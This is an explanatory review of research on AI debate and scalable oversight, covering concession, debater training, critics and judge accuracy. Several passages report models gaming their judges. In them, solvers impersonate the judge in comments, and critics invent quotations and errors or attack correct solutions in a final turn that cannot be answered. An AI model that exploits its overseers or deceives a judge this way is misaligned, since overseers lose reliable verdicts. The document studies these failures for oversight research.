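They wrote 100 pairs of specific statements, ten for each of ten little-known developments in science and technology. Each development also had a pair of general beliefs, one true and one false. For example, one false general belief is that supersonic aircraft have never existed. The false specific statement is that American policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s focused on exploratory research, and the true one is that it constrained an existing market.

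Without the broader belief, the debater defending exploratory research could say that officials were researching the noise of airliners already in service. That apparent defence accepts that supersonic airliners existed and leaves very little to argue about. The prompt prevented this by requiring arguments to follow from the assigned belief and never to assume the opposing one, "even if it conflicts with your prior knowledge". It also forbade the debater to concede or abandon its statement, and repeated both rules before each speech.

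Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated every pair of statements in three rounds of simultaneous speeches, each up to 100 words long. The debaters did not know what the judge believed. The researchers say the requirement kept each side's position consistent across all the debates on a topic. But they imposed it in every debate, so the results don't show how often the debaters would have converged without it.

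The requirement also has a drawback, because it ties a statement that is hard to check to one that may be easy to reject. A judge who remembers Concorde will immediately dismiss the case for exploratory research, however well the debater argues about the policy of the 1970s. The debater also has to say things that are plainly false, and older models conceded most under that condition. An organiser might do better to choose a broader belief that is contestable, or to list the specific claims that each side must not accept.

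Debate made human judges more accurate. The accuracy of their majority votes rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, a slightly larger gain than for individual answers. When the researchers instead asked about a different statement on the same topic, 58.4% of the judges answered correctly, which was not a statistically clear improvement on chance.

Debate did not reliably help model judges. Results were mixed for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the accuracy of the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. None of these figures measures how hard the debaters tried. If Opus had argued weakly for the false statements, that too would have made human judges more accurate.

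### Speaking at the same time or in turn

When debaters speak in turn, the second can respond to what the first has just said, but the first may never get to reply. Carro and colleagues used simultaneous rounds in 2026 because second speakers had won more often in their 2025 experiment. In *On scalable oversight*, however, speaking order made no significant difference to the judges' accuracy.

These findings are compatible. Suppose speaking second makes any debater somewhat more likely to win. If the debater defending the right answer speaks second in half of the debates, the judge will be right more often in those and less often in the rest, so average accuracy will hardly change. Individual verdicts will still depend on who spoke last. Someone running a single debate to settle a question therefore has more reason to worry about order than someone averaging over thousands of debates.

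Simultaneous rounds also make it easier to tell whether an opponent caused a concession. Both debaters write their opening speeches before reading anything from the other side, so the opponent cannot have caused a concession in an opening speech. A debater that defends its answer well at first and gives it up later may have yielded to its opponent.

Judges in *On scalable oversight* were about as accurate after one round of debate as after three. But a single round leaves no room for refutation, and in the debate about Teena's hike, the reply exposed the misleading quotation. Two or three rounds allow for an attack and an answer. A longer debate gives the models more opportunities to give in, and there is little evidence that it would be worth that risk.

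The order on the page can also affect the verdict, because a model judge tends to favour answers in one position, first or second. Khan and colleagues had the judge read each transcript in both orders. Assigning the order at random works nearly as well on average and needs half as many judge calls, but it doesn't reveal whether a particular verdict would have changed with the order. To allow the swap, the debaters' prompts should leave out names and answer letters, so that no speech refers to "answer B".

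### Hostile words between models that agree

A model can follow all these instructions and sound thoroughly opposed to its opponent. Qian tested how much such a tone reveals about the model's own view, using discussions of 50 opinion questions on politics and society in which models could revise their answers. Groups of two or three models first answered independently, then replied to one another's arguments. The prompt for each reply asked for a friendly tone that sought common ground, a neutral tone, or a hostile tone that challenged the other's position. With every reply, the model privately recorded how far it agreed with the argument it was answering and which option it now preferred.

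| | Friendly instructions | Hostile instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Replies reporting strong agreement | 70.7–96.3% | 9.5–19.3% |

The ranges cover groups of identical models, of different models from one developer's family, and of models from different families. A model from outside these families rated the replies without seeing the labels or the instructions. Its ratings matched the reported level of agreement in 82% to 92% of cases, so the tone did show in the text. However, it judged some of the reservations rather weak, and in groups of two it rated about a quarter of the replies labelled "mild agreement" as strong agreement.

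In groups of two, a model switched its preferred option in only 4% to 5% of turns. Across all the groups, 92.2% to 96.6% of final choices matched the initial ones. Qian could also read the probabilities behind two models' answers. An opponent's objection changed the probability of a model's existing option by an average of only about three percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B and one for Inkling. But in 46 of 55 cases, Qwen went from fully to only partially endorsing its earlier explanation.

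The agreement labels can help show when a model has really changed its mind. When a model reported strong agreement with a peer who had just mildly disagreed with it, it switched its option every time in groups of identical or related models, and 55% of the time in mixed groups. When it answered mild disagreement with mild disagreement, it switched at most 3.1% of the time. Strong agreement after mild disagreement must have been rare. In pairs of identical models, it can't have occurred in more than 4.1% of turns, the share in which a model switched at all.

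Hostile exchanges did not drive many of Qian's models off their positions, but the models had chosen those positions themselves, so this stability may not carry over to assigned sides. Two copies that had picked the same option could exchange hostile replies for several rounds and still support it. A harsh tone is therefore no evidence that anyone is defending the other answer, and the organiser of an assigned-side debate has to compare what each speech supports with the side it was meant to support. Since the questions had no right answers, the experiment also cannot show whether hostility improved the discussion.

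### Telling models not to agree

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* tested how models' agreeableness affects discussions with measurable outcomes. Prompts set each model at one of eight levels, from a "troublemaker" who thinks independently and disagrees readily to a "peacemaker" who seeks harmony even when that makes its answers less accurate. Groups of only very agreeable models did worst, and combining a troublemaker with a peacemaker gave the best results. When a separate judge chose the answer, the judge's agreeableness made little difference.

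Two debaters with eight levels each give 64 combinations. The best result of 64 will be partly due to luck, so the winning mixture needs checking on fresh questions. The mixture also suits a discussion, where a model has to recognise a better answer, but in an assigned-side debate a model that seeks agreement would be a liability.

*Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026) gave models different roles in choosing a portfolio of shares, such as concentrating on the wider economy or on price patterns. Each model proposed a portfolio, criticised the others' proposals and revised its own. Disagreement, measured by how differently the models divided their money, fell most sharply at the first revision. In one set-up with four models and five rounds, the proportion held in cash ranged from 10% to 50% in the first proposals and from 55% to 61% at the end.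 Even aggressive prompts against convergence did not prevent it.

When two models' portfolios became too similar, the researchers made them revise again under a stricter rule that let them change no more than 10% of a portfolio. Across 35 market scenarios, this raised the Sharpe ratio, which compares return with risk, by 0.14. Gentler reminders to stay independent had no measurable effect. The improvement was statistically significant, but it was one success among several attempted remedies, and it almost disappeared when the researchers added a third model. Some of the weaker results, including those from the five-round discussions, are based on two or three scenarios.

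The reminder differs from the 10% limit in much the same way that a general ban on conceding differs from the required line of reasoning in the supersonic debates. A model can satisfy a request to be independent with a few independent-sounding sentences, but anyone can check whether it has changed more than a tenth of its portfolio. Limits on revision have a drawback in discussions of factual questions, where freezing the first answer prevented more corrections than collapses. Assigned-side debates avoid this problem because the debaters are not supposed to revise their answers.

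Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *CONSENSAGENT*, had more success with prompts. Their system rewrites the prompts during a discussion in response to what the models have said to one another. On six sets of reasoning questions, it was more accurate than a single model or other forms of discussion. Pitre and colleagues wanted the models to reach a correct consensus in fewer rounds, while Huang and colleagues wanted them to go on disagreeing, so this result conflicts less with the trading results than it might seem to.

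### Models from different families

Copies of one model share their training and therefore many of their opinions, so one way to get disagreement without asking for it is to mix models from different developers. In Qian's discussions, mixed pairs given hostile instructions reported mild disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% for pairs of identical models, which mostly reported mild agreement. Mixing models made little difference to how often they changed position.

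Mixing also did little for accuracy in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. The next table gives results for groups of three models on 1,000 hard multiple-choice questions. The last column shows how often the models did not all end with the right answer, counting only questions on which they disagreed at first and at least one was right.

| Group | Accuracy | Failed to agree on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
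| Three Qwen | 72.1% | 31.7% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 73.0% | 27.5% |
| One Qwen, two Llama | 70.4% | 33.3% |
| Three Llama | 65.2% | 36.6% |

Replacing one Qwen model with a Llama model produced nine more correct answers per thousand questions, but replacing a second lost more than those nine. Which models took part mattered more than whether they differed. Models from different developers can also give the same answer. In one of the trading scenarios, three combinations of OpenAI and Google models produced identical portfolios.

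Mixing models had a much larger effect on questions of policy. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) had three models argue for one policy option each, then had seven others rank the options, each judging by an assigned value such as security or simplicity. When one model played every part, the rankings tended to favour the same option whatever the assigned value. With a different small model in each of the seven roles, the measured clustering of first choices fell from 70.9% to 46.1% on child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% on housing. Sela contrasts this with earlier work on questions with right answers, where mixing models did not reduce convergence.

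Some of that variety came from models that did not stick to their assigned value. Three of the seven had to judge by security. Gemma2-9B did so consistently, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B often drifted into arguments about performance. Sela had a stronger model rate how faithfully each one reasoned from its value, from 0 to 1, and Gemma scored about 0.97 and Qwen about 0.59. Overall, both sides reasoned faithfully in only about half of the expected conflicts between values. A spread of opinions can therefore hide models' failure to keep to their assigned values.

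These small models also responded badly to criticism. In an earlier version of the system, Sela showed each model summaries of all the others' objections and asked it to reconsider. The models switched to whichever option had drawn no criticism, usually one that none of them had supported at the start.

The most encouraging evidence for mixing models comes from panels of judges. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven model judges read a debate, discuss it and then answer again. After discussion, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels made up only of Claude Sonnet 4. Outnumbered judges in the single-model panels gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, while those in the mixed panels gave up wrong answers more often. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the variety of models may not explain all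 of the improvement.

Using different models as debaters can make the sides unequal. Khan and colleagues found that a debater's persuasiveness depended more on the underlying model than on any other factor. In one match, GPT-3.5-Turbo won only 18% of its debates against GPT-4-Turbo, although each defended the right answer equally often. With a pair like that, the verdict from a single debate depends more on which model got which side than on the question, so the organiser has to run every debate again with the sides exchanged.

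## Training models to argue either side

Prompts can only draw on what a model already does. A developer can also train a model to argue by rewarding it when a judge accepts its side. Training may make a model oppose the other side in earnest without making its arguments sound, so evaluators need to check separately whether it really opposes and whether its arguments hold up.

The simplest method is imitation. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected. Its rating rose, though not to the level of Claude 2.0, and it still could not produce compelling debates or follow complicated prompts. The model could process only about 4,000 tokens at a time, so the researchers had to shorten the stories for training and test it on magazine articles instead. They also suggested using helpful-only models but did not test this.

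Imitation shows a model what debaters write, but not which speeches work. Self-play supplies that information.

### Rewarding whatever persuades the judge

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes self-play with models based on Claude 2, using questions about stories that the judge could not read. Each training step works like this:

1. The model writes one argument for answer A and, separately, one for answer B.
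2. A program marks the quotations that match the story.
3. The judge, another language model, reads the question, both answers and both arguments. Before choosing a letter, it computes a raw score for each one, called a logit.
4. The argument for A earns A's logit minus B's, and the argument for B earns the reverse. Training makes the model more likely to write arguments that earn high rewards.

The difference between the logits is the logarithm of the judge's odds:

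reward for A = z_A − z_B = ln(P_A / P_B).

If the judge assigns a probability of 80% to A and 20% to B, the argument for A gets a reward of ln 4, or about 1.39, and the argument for B gets −1.39. The reward does not depend on which answer is correct. Conceding raises the judge's probability for the other side and lowers the debater's own reward, so training discourages concession even when the assigned answer is false.

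The two debaters never saw each other's arguments. Each wrote a single speech against an imagined opponent, because in earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. The experiment could therefore show whether a model learned to advocate, but not whether it learned to rebut.

The debaters' Elo ratings rose with training. The Anthropic update charts the ratings separately for correct and incorrect answers but does not state how much each side gained. Its author read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and found that the debater seemed to get better with training at choosing evidence for its assigned answer.

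In a further experiment, the judge also trained, using the correct answers to the training questions. The next table compares its accuracy on 500 new questions with that of a "blind" judge that trained on the same questions but never saw the arguments.

| Training steps | Judge that read the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

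The improvement came from training the judge. Each figure combines debates between debaters of various strengths, and stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. Accuracy fell considerably when one debater was stronger than the other, although the trained judge did better than the untrained one.

### More quotations, little rebuttal

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) improved the judge's accuracy by training only the debaters. They trained Llama-3-8B to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates, then had it practise against itself. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had already trained on human verdicts. Without that training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time.

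The debates had two rounds of simultaneous speeches. For each debate, the researchers picked one side and had the model write two versions of the speech at each of that side's turns. Two openings with two follow-ups each gave four endings. The reward for an opening was the judge's average confidence in that side across the two endings that followed it.

Suppose one opening leads to confidences of 70% and 50%, and the other to 45% and 35%. Their rewards are 0.60 and 0.40. Arnesen and colleagues turned this difference into a target for how strongly the model should prefer the first opening:

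P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (0.60 − 0.40))) ≈ 0.80.

Training then adjusts how likely the model is to write each opening, relative to its starting version, until its preference approaches 80%. A large difference in the judge's confidence therefore changes the model more than a small one does.

Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer to the same question, so how easy that answer is to defend doesn't affect the comparison. Differences in how easy answers were to defend made it hard to compare a model's arguments for answers it believed and disbelieved. A debater with a nearly hopeless answer can still learn which of two speeches is better.

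The debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% after imitation training to 67% after self-play. The judge became four percentage points more accurate, although the training did not use information about which answers were correct. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the version that had only imitated transcripts. The trained consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of the material it quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first. The debater also learned more than the quirks of one judge. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the different versions of the debater, their win rates correlated at 0.98 with those under the original judge, compared with 0.51 for the consultants.

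However, it was not clear that the debaters learned to answer each other. The researchers compared debate with three forms of consultancy to find out what helped the judge.

| What the judge read | Judge correct |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, in separate sessions, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, in one transcript | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

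In the third row, the judge saw the case for both answers, but neither consultant had seen the other's, so most of debate's advantage over a single consultant did not depend on rebuttal. One-round debates, which allow no rebuttal, gave the same accuracy as two-round debates. In one transcript, each trained debater began its second speech by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words. The debaters had learned the form of a rebuttal, but Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that rebuttals affected the verdicts.

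Both experiments show that a model can learn to argue more persuasively for an assigned answer. However, they are early and used models that are now old, and both relied on stories and checked quotations, which suit debate unusually well. Neither experiment measured the debater's prior beliefs, so it is unclear whether training reduced weak advocacy or only improved the speeches on both sides.

### Critics that stop conceding

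Mathematics is a harder test because debaters with wrong answers often conceded there. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model as both solver and critic, before a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. They compared three protocols:

- *One turn*: the solver gives a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is right.
- *Two turns*: a critic responds to the solution before the judge decides.
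- *Three turns*: the solver also replies to the critic.

The judge votes eight times. If a share *r* of the votes favours the solver, the solver earns *r* and the critic earns 1 − *r*. Suppose the critic correctly identifies the solution as right. It earns nothing if it concedes and all eight votes go to the solver, but 0.125 if it invents an objection that wins one vote. Apart from penalties for length or formatting, an objection can never earn less than that concession.

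The critic often conceded early in training but rarely later. Training produced the same behaviour whether the critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Some of its objections were sound, such as that the solver had skipped a step. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles sometimes won a few votes but seldom a majority.

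Training with this critic still improved the solver. The next table compares the solver's highest accuracy on new problems with that of a solver rewarded using the answer key.

| Source of the solver's reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone (72.6) and the answer key (77.3), reaching 74.7. The comparison is based on three training runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with the answer key. The calculation also treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

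The critic helped more later in training. Without it, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because the solver was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, every model trained alone on a language model's verdicts learned to exploit them. With a critic, the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. This helps developers who have no answer key, because they cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

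The critic could exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

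They contrast their results with a smaller 2026 project that trained Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics, with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B as judge. In its longest protocol, the solver proposed a solution, the critic responded, the solver replied and the critic spoke last. The critic learned to attack every solution, right or wrong, in harsh, emphatic language. It also learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct, then denounce it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge began rejecting correct solutions far more often. A stronger judge was slower to give in to the same tactics.

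The solver's accuracy still rose. The judge may have remained more likely to accept a good solution than a bad one, which would be enough to reward the solver for improving. The project reported only one run of each protocol, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But the project shows that a critic can help train a better solver while becoming less honest itself. That might be acceptable to someone who only wants to use the solver, but not to someone who needs a verdict on a particular solution, because the critic may have persuaded the judge to reject a correct one.

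### Whether a reply exposes a bluff

The judge's strength affected what the critic learned. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. In two-turn debates, the critic then mainly bluffed by making up quotations or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it.

Adding a third turn, in which the solver replied, made the weakened judge more reliable and the solver more accurate. The solver became almost as accurate as it was after two-turn training with the normal judge. With the normal judge, the third turn brought no further benefit. The replies were not good examples of argument, since the solver answered the bluffs with capital letters, bold text and accusations of its own.

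In this protocol, the side under attack had the last word, whereas in the Qwen project the critic did. The two experiments also used different models, judges and problems, so the order may not have caused the difference. But an organiser who uses a trained critic has good reason not to let it make a new accusation that nobody can answer.

The critic's unsound objections did not come simply from an inability to recognise correct solutions. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward a critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to classify them reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change, or too erratic, for the critic to learn much from them.

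The evidence is also unclear on how much the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, critics that were not trained alongside the solver worked no better than no critic. By contrast, *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), which imitates training by choosing the best of many samples, found that critiques helped but optimising the critic added little.

### A debater told to mislead

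Kenton and colleagues also gave some debaters instructions that worked against an accurate verdict. One solver, told to give wrong answers, did so at first, but with training it began solving the problems properly and reached about the same peak accuracy as an ordinary solver. The researchers suggest that solving the problems properly was the easier way to persuade the judge.

In runs with the weakened judge, the critic was also told to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion. The critic invented errors, and training did not correct this. The judge became less reliable than in debates without such instructions, although the solver's peak accuracy was about the same.

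The rewards may explain why the two cases differed. A solver that gives wrong answers tends to lose votes, so training discourages wrong answers even when the solver has been instructed to lose. But training can preserve a critic's dishonesty, because talking the judge out of a correct solution wins votes. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because the debaters were only following a prompt. A model that had learned to mislead during earlier training might be harder to correct.

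### Training models to hold their ground in discussion

When a model can revise its answers during a discussion, it should keep the right ones and give up the wrong ones. Training it only to resist persuasion would help only with the first. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) compared that approach with training models both to resist and to accept persuasion.

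They had two small models discuss trivia questions and write several alternative replies at each turn, some under instructions to resist the other model and some under instructions to accept its view. This produced a branching tree of possible conversations. Each reply earned a point if it gave the right answer, plus the scores of all the replies that followed directly from it:

score = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + sum of the scores of the next replies.

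A reply that only expressed disagreement could therefore score well if it led to right answers later. The researchers trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message. One version learned only from examples of resisting a wrong answer, another only from examples of accepting a right one, and a third from an equal mix of both. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B.

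| Training | Kept a right answer when challenged | Accepted a correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only for resistance left the 70B model almost unable to accept corrections. It did not help the model keep right answers either, although results varied widely between runs, and in some runs the model stopped answering questions altogether. With the same training, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B kept right answers 55% of the time, up from 27%, but accepted corrections only 19% of the time, down from 59%. In discussions with a partner, the resistant 70B model tended to disagree with everything, and it lowered the pair's accuracy.

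Balanced training avoided this. When a user merely expressed doubt and asked whether the model was sure, the untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the balanced version's stayed at about 73%. The balanced version also worked better with the 8B model. Without the training, the pair did much worse when the 70B model answered first, because it was then the first to be swayed. Balanced training removed most of that difference.

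Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict whether a balanced 8B model would switch answers in 96% of cases, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the messages sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to choose whichever answer it rated more plausible. This helps when it can recognise a right answer that it failed to produce, but not when it strongly favours a wrong one.

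A model trained this way would probably argue poorly for an assigned answer. If told to argue that the coat costs £80, it might concede as soon as its opponent showed that £75 was right. Training against conformity may therefore not prevent concession.

Other training goes further and discourages disagreement itself. Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Variance*, trained groups of models with a reward of four parts:

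reward = α × stability + β × agreement + γ × group certainty + λ × correctness.

Stability means keeping the same answer from round to round, and agreement means giving the same answer as the other models, preferably from the start. Group certainty is higher when the final answers agree and removing one model would not change the result. Correctness depends on whether the majority answer matches the answer key. The weights on these four parts differ by model, and stability, agreement and group certainty count more for models that had been less stable.

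Five models that all gave the same wrong answer throughout would earn full marks on every part except correctness, so that part has to stop the group from settling on errors. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 68.4% for an untrained group to 92.3%, while the average share of pairs that disagreed fell from 17.2% to 3.8%. Removing any one of the first three parts lowered accuracy by four to eight points. Tang and colleagues did not remove correctness in that comparison, so it does not show how much of the gain came simply from training on right answers.

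*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) focuses on choosing between answers. It selects questions on which a model's own attempts disagree, then trains the model to solve them and to tell the conflicting answers apart. Both methods need an answer key for training, and neither teaches a model to defend a side.

Even participation in a discussion can be hard to reward. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), models stopped responding to one another during training and gave only a final answer. The researchers then rewarded phrases such as "I agree", "but I think" and "skeptical". This encourages models to mention their peers, but they can earn the reward by using the phrases without considering anyone's reasoning.

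### What an objection is worth after training

Training can replace too little opposition with spurious opposition. An untrained critic may concede too easily, but at least its decision to object can reveal something about the solution. Suppose a quarter of all solutions are wrong, and a critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. When it objects, the probability that the solution is wrong is

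(0.25 × 0.80) / (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20) = 57%.

Now suppose that training makes it object to every wrong solution and 95% of the right ones. It misses nothing, but after an objection the probability that the solution is wrong is only

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.95) = 26%.

That is barely higher than before the critic spoke. The judge now has to decide whether the objection is sound, and a weak judge may choose the critic's side because it sounds more certain.

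A developer can measure this by giving the critic solutions known to be right. The share it attacks measures how readily it objects, and the share the judge then rejects measures how much harm those objections do. The same test on wrong solutions shows whether the critic finds the actual error or just objects to something. Developers should run both tests at several points in training, because in the Qwen project the solver kept improving while the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

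The researchers on that project suggest penalising a critic when the solver shows its objection to be spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time, but they had not yet tested either change. The penalty would require some way to decide when an objection was spurious. Otherwise, the solver might learn to dismiss sound criticism, just as the critic had learned to attack sound solutions.

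## Reading a verdict when one side may have argued weakly

A judge may pick the right answer after weighing two strong cases, or because one debater gave up. Either verdict counts the same toward the judge's accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the debate helped.

### How concessions inflate accuracy

Suppose the debater with the wrong answer concedes in a share *c* of debates, and the judge then always picks the right answer. In the remaining, contested debates, the judge is right in a share *a*. Overall accuracy is

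accuracy = c + (1 − c)a,

which gives the accuracy in contested debates as

a = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c).

If the judge is right in 76% of all debates and the wrong side concedes in 30% of them, then *a* is (0.76 − 0.30) / 0.70, or about 66%. Model judges scored 76% in the story debates of Khan and colleagues, but the 30% is invented, and concessions were rare in those debates. The next table keeps accuracy at 76% and varies the share of concessions.

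| Debates in which the wrong side concedes | Accuracy in contested debates |
|---|---|
| 0% | 76% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 30% | 66% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 52% |

If the wrong side concedes in half of the debates, the judge does little better than a coin toss in the other half.

The formula does not show how accurate the judge would have been if every debater had defended its assigned side to the end. Models may concede mostly on easy questions, which the judge might have answered correctly anyway. Weak advocacy can also inflate accuracy, but the formula omits it because nobody can count it by reading transcripts.

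### When the debater does not know the answer

The formula assumes that only the wrong side concedes, so the debaters must know which answer is wrong. Suppose instead that debaters concede whenever they disbelieve their assigned answer, and that they are right to do so in a share *p* of those debates. If the judge always accepts the concession,

accuracy = cp + (1 − c)a.

In the hypothetical case, accuracy is 76% if the debaters' beliefs are always right (*p* = 1). It falls to 70% if they are right four times out of five, and to 61% if they are right only half the time. At that last rate, the concessions slightly lower accuracy instead of inflating it.

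When one side concedes a debate, the judge gets the answer the model would have given if asked directly. That is useful when the model is reliable, but people use debate for questions where they can't tell whether it is. The inflation also disappears if the model could give the right answer but is willing to hide it, because such a model has no reason to concede.

This is why Khan and colleagues tuned their debaters on Elo ratings. Suppose debater F always argues for its assigned answer, while debater C concedes whenever it has the wrong one. When two copies of C debate each other, the judge is right every time, so a developer who looked only at the judge's accuracy would choose C. But when C debates F, it loses every debate in which it has the wrong answer. If it wins 66% of the other half, it wins 33% overall, which puts its rating about 120 points below F's.

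### Whether truth is easier to argue

People disagree about why models argue badly for wrong answers. One view is that truth is easier to argue, as Irving and his co-authors hoped when they proposed debate. If so, good arguments for a wrong answer are scarce, and a weak case for one is a sign that debate is working. The other view is that developers trained the models to be honest. In that case, truth may lose its advantage when a model is willing to deceive.

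Both views can explain why models do worse when arguing for wrong answers, or for answers they don't believe, as in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They differ on what should happen when the advocates try harder. If truth has a real advantage, judges should remain accurate, or become more accurate, as both sides improve. But if the advantage comes from the models' reluctance to deceive, judges should become less accurate once the model defending the false answer overcomes that reluctance.

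Khan and colleagues tested this by making their debaters more persuasive. Most debaters wrote between 4 and 32 drafts of each speech and used the most persuasive one. For some, a critic also suggested improvements. Copies of each debater then argued against each other on 400 new questions. The higher the debater's Elo rating, the more often the judge was right. This held for three model judges, although the weaker judges were less accurate throughout. Human judges were also less accurate when both debaters had low ratings.

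In consultancy, extra drafts helped the wrong side more, and judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had left consultants more room to improve when arguing for wrong answers, which supports the second view. In debate, however, extra drafts helped the right side more, so having an opponent made a difference.

Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) suggested letting a model choose which answer to argue for, even if it might be secretly pursuing its own aims, provided that developers train it to be as convincing as possible. Khan objected that a lone consultant can make a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational. A non-expert might accept either case alone, but can compare the two in a debate.

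The consultancy result is less secure than the debate result. One of Arnesen's co-authors on the self-play study said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the model judge in the earlier consultancy experiment had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. With a judge that trusting, accuracy was bound to fall towards 50% as consultants became more convincing. In the self-play study, which used a less trusting judge, stronger debaters still raised accuracy, but stronger consultants did not clearly lower it.

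The advantage of arguing for the right answer also depended on evidence the judge could trust. When Khan and colleagues removed the program that marks genuine quotations, the judge became less accurate because debaters with wrong answers could lie more easily. When debaters could present only quotations, with no arguments of their own, the judge was more accurate than in the normal debates, so the freedom to argue helped the wrong side.

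These experiments put limited pressure on the side arguing for the false answer, because even the best of 32 drafts is one that a model trained to be honest would write. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is "unclear if debate will be a suitable technique for deceptive models".

### Advocates who lie in earnest

Human debaters have no training that discourages them from arguing for a false answer. Michael and colleagues ranked the 19 people in their experiment on two leaderboards, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones. A debater's score depended only on the final probability the judge gave to their answer, so a debater with the wrong answer had an incentive to mislead the judge.

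| Who argued | Judge correct in debate | Judge correct in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

All the judges were human. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived them 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who caught the model in a clumsy lie could tell which side it was on, whereas an honest consultant could never fully remove their doubts.

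GPT-4's weak advocacy therefore made consultancy look better than it would have looked with a skilled liar as the consultant, which helps explain why debate had no advantage over consultancy with GPT-4. Weak advocacy can make either procedure look better, so comparisons should check for it in both.

The human debates are the best evidence that truth's advantage does not come only from honesty training. Skilled debaters tried hard to defend the wrong answer, and judges still chose the right one 84% of the time. That accuracy differed significantly from human consultancy (*p* = 0.04), but not from GPT-4 debates. The researchers introduced consultancy and the GPT-4 debates partway through the experiment, so the conditions were not perfectly matched.

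Michael and colleagues warn that the dishonest debaters may have missed their best strategies or given up too easily. The honest debaters made mistakes too, failing to use important evidence from the story in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. Better debaters might therefore raise or lower the judge's accuracy, depending on which side improved more.

Both views can explain the results of a small replication. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran the story experiment on 40 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and one draft per speech.

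| What the judge had | Judge correct |
|---|---|
| The question and two answers only | 40.0% |
| A consultant with the wrong answer | 32.5% |
| A consultant with the right answer | 97.5% |
| A debate | 82.5% |
| The story itself | 85.0% |

The two consultancy rows average 65%, although Fleming's table lists the average as 57.5%. Debate did much better than either figure, even without the selection of persuasive drafts.

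A consultant arguing for the right answer raised the number of correct verdicts from 16 to 39, while one arguing for the wrong answer lowered it only to 13. This asymmetry could arise because truth is easier to argue or because GPT-4-Turbo was reluctant to mislead. The judge was also wrong about most questions before hearing a consultant, which left fewer correct verdicts to overturn. Fleming had planned to test a Llama base model, which has had no honesty training, but technical problems prevented it. That test could have helped separate the first two explanations.

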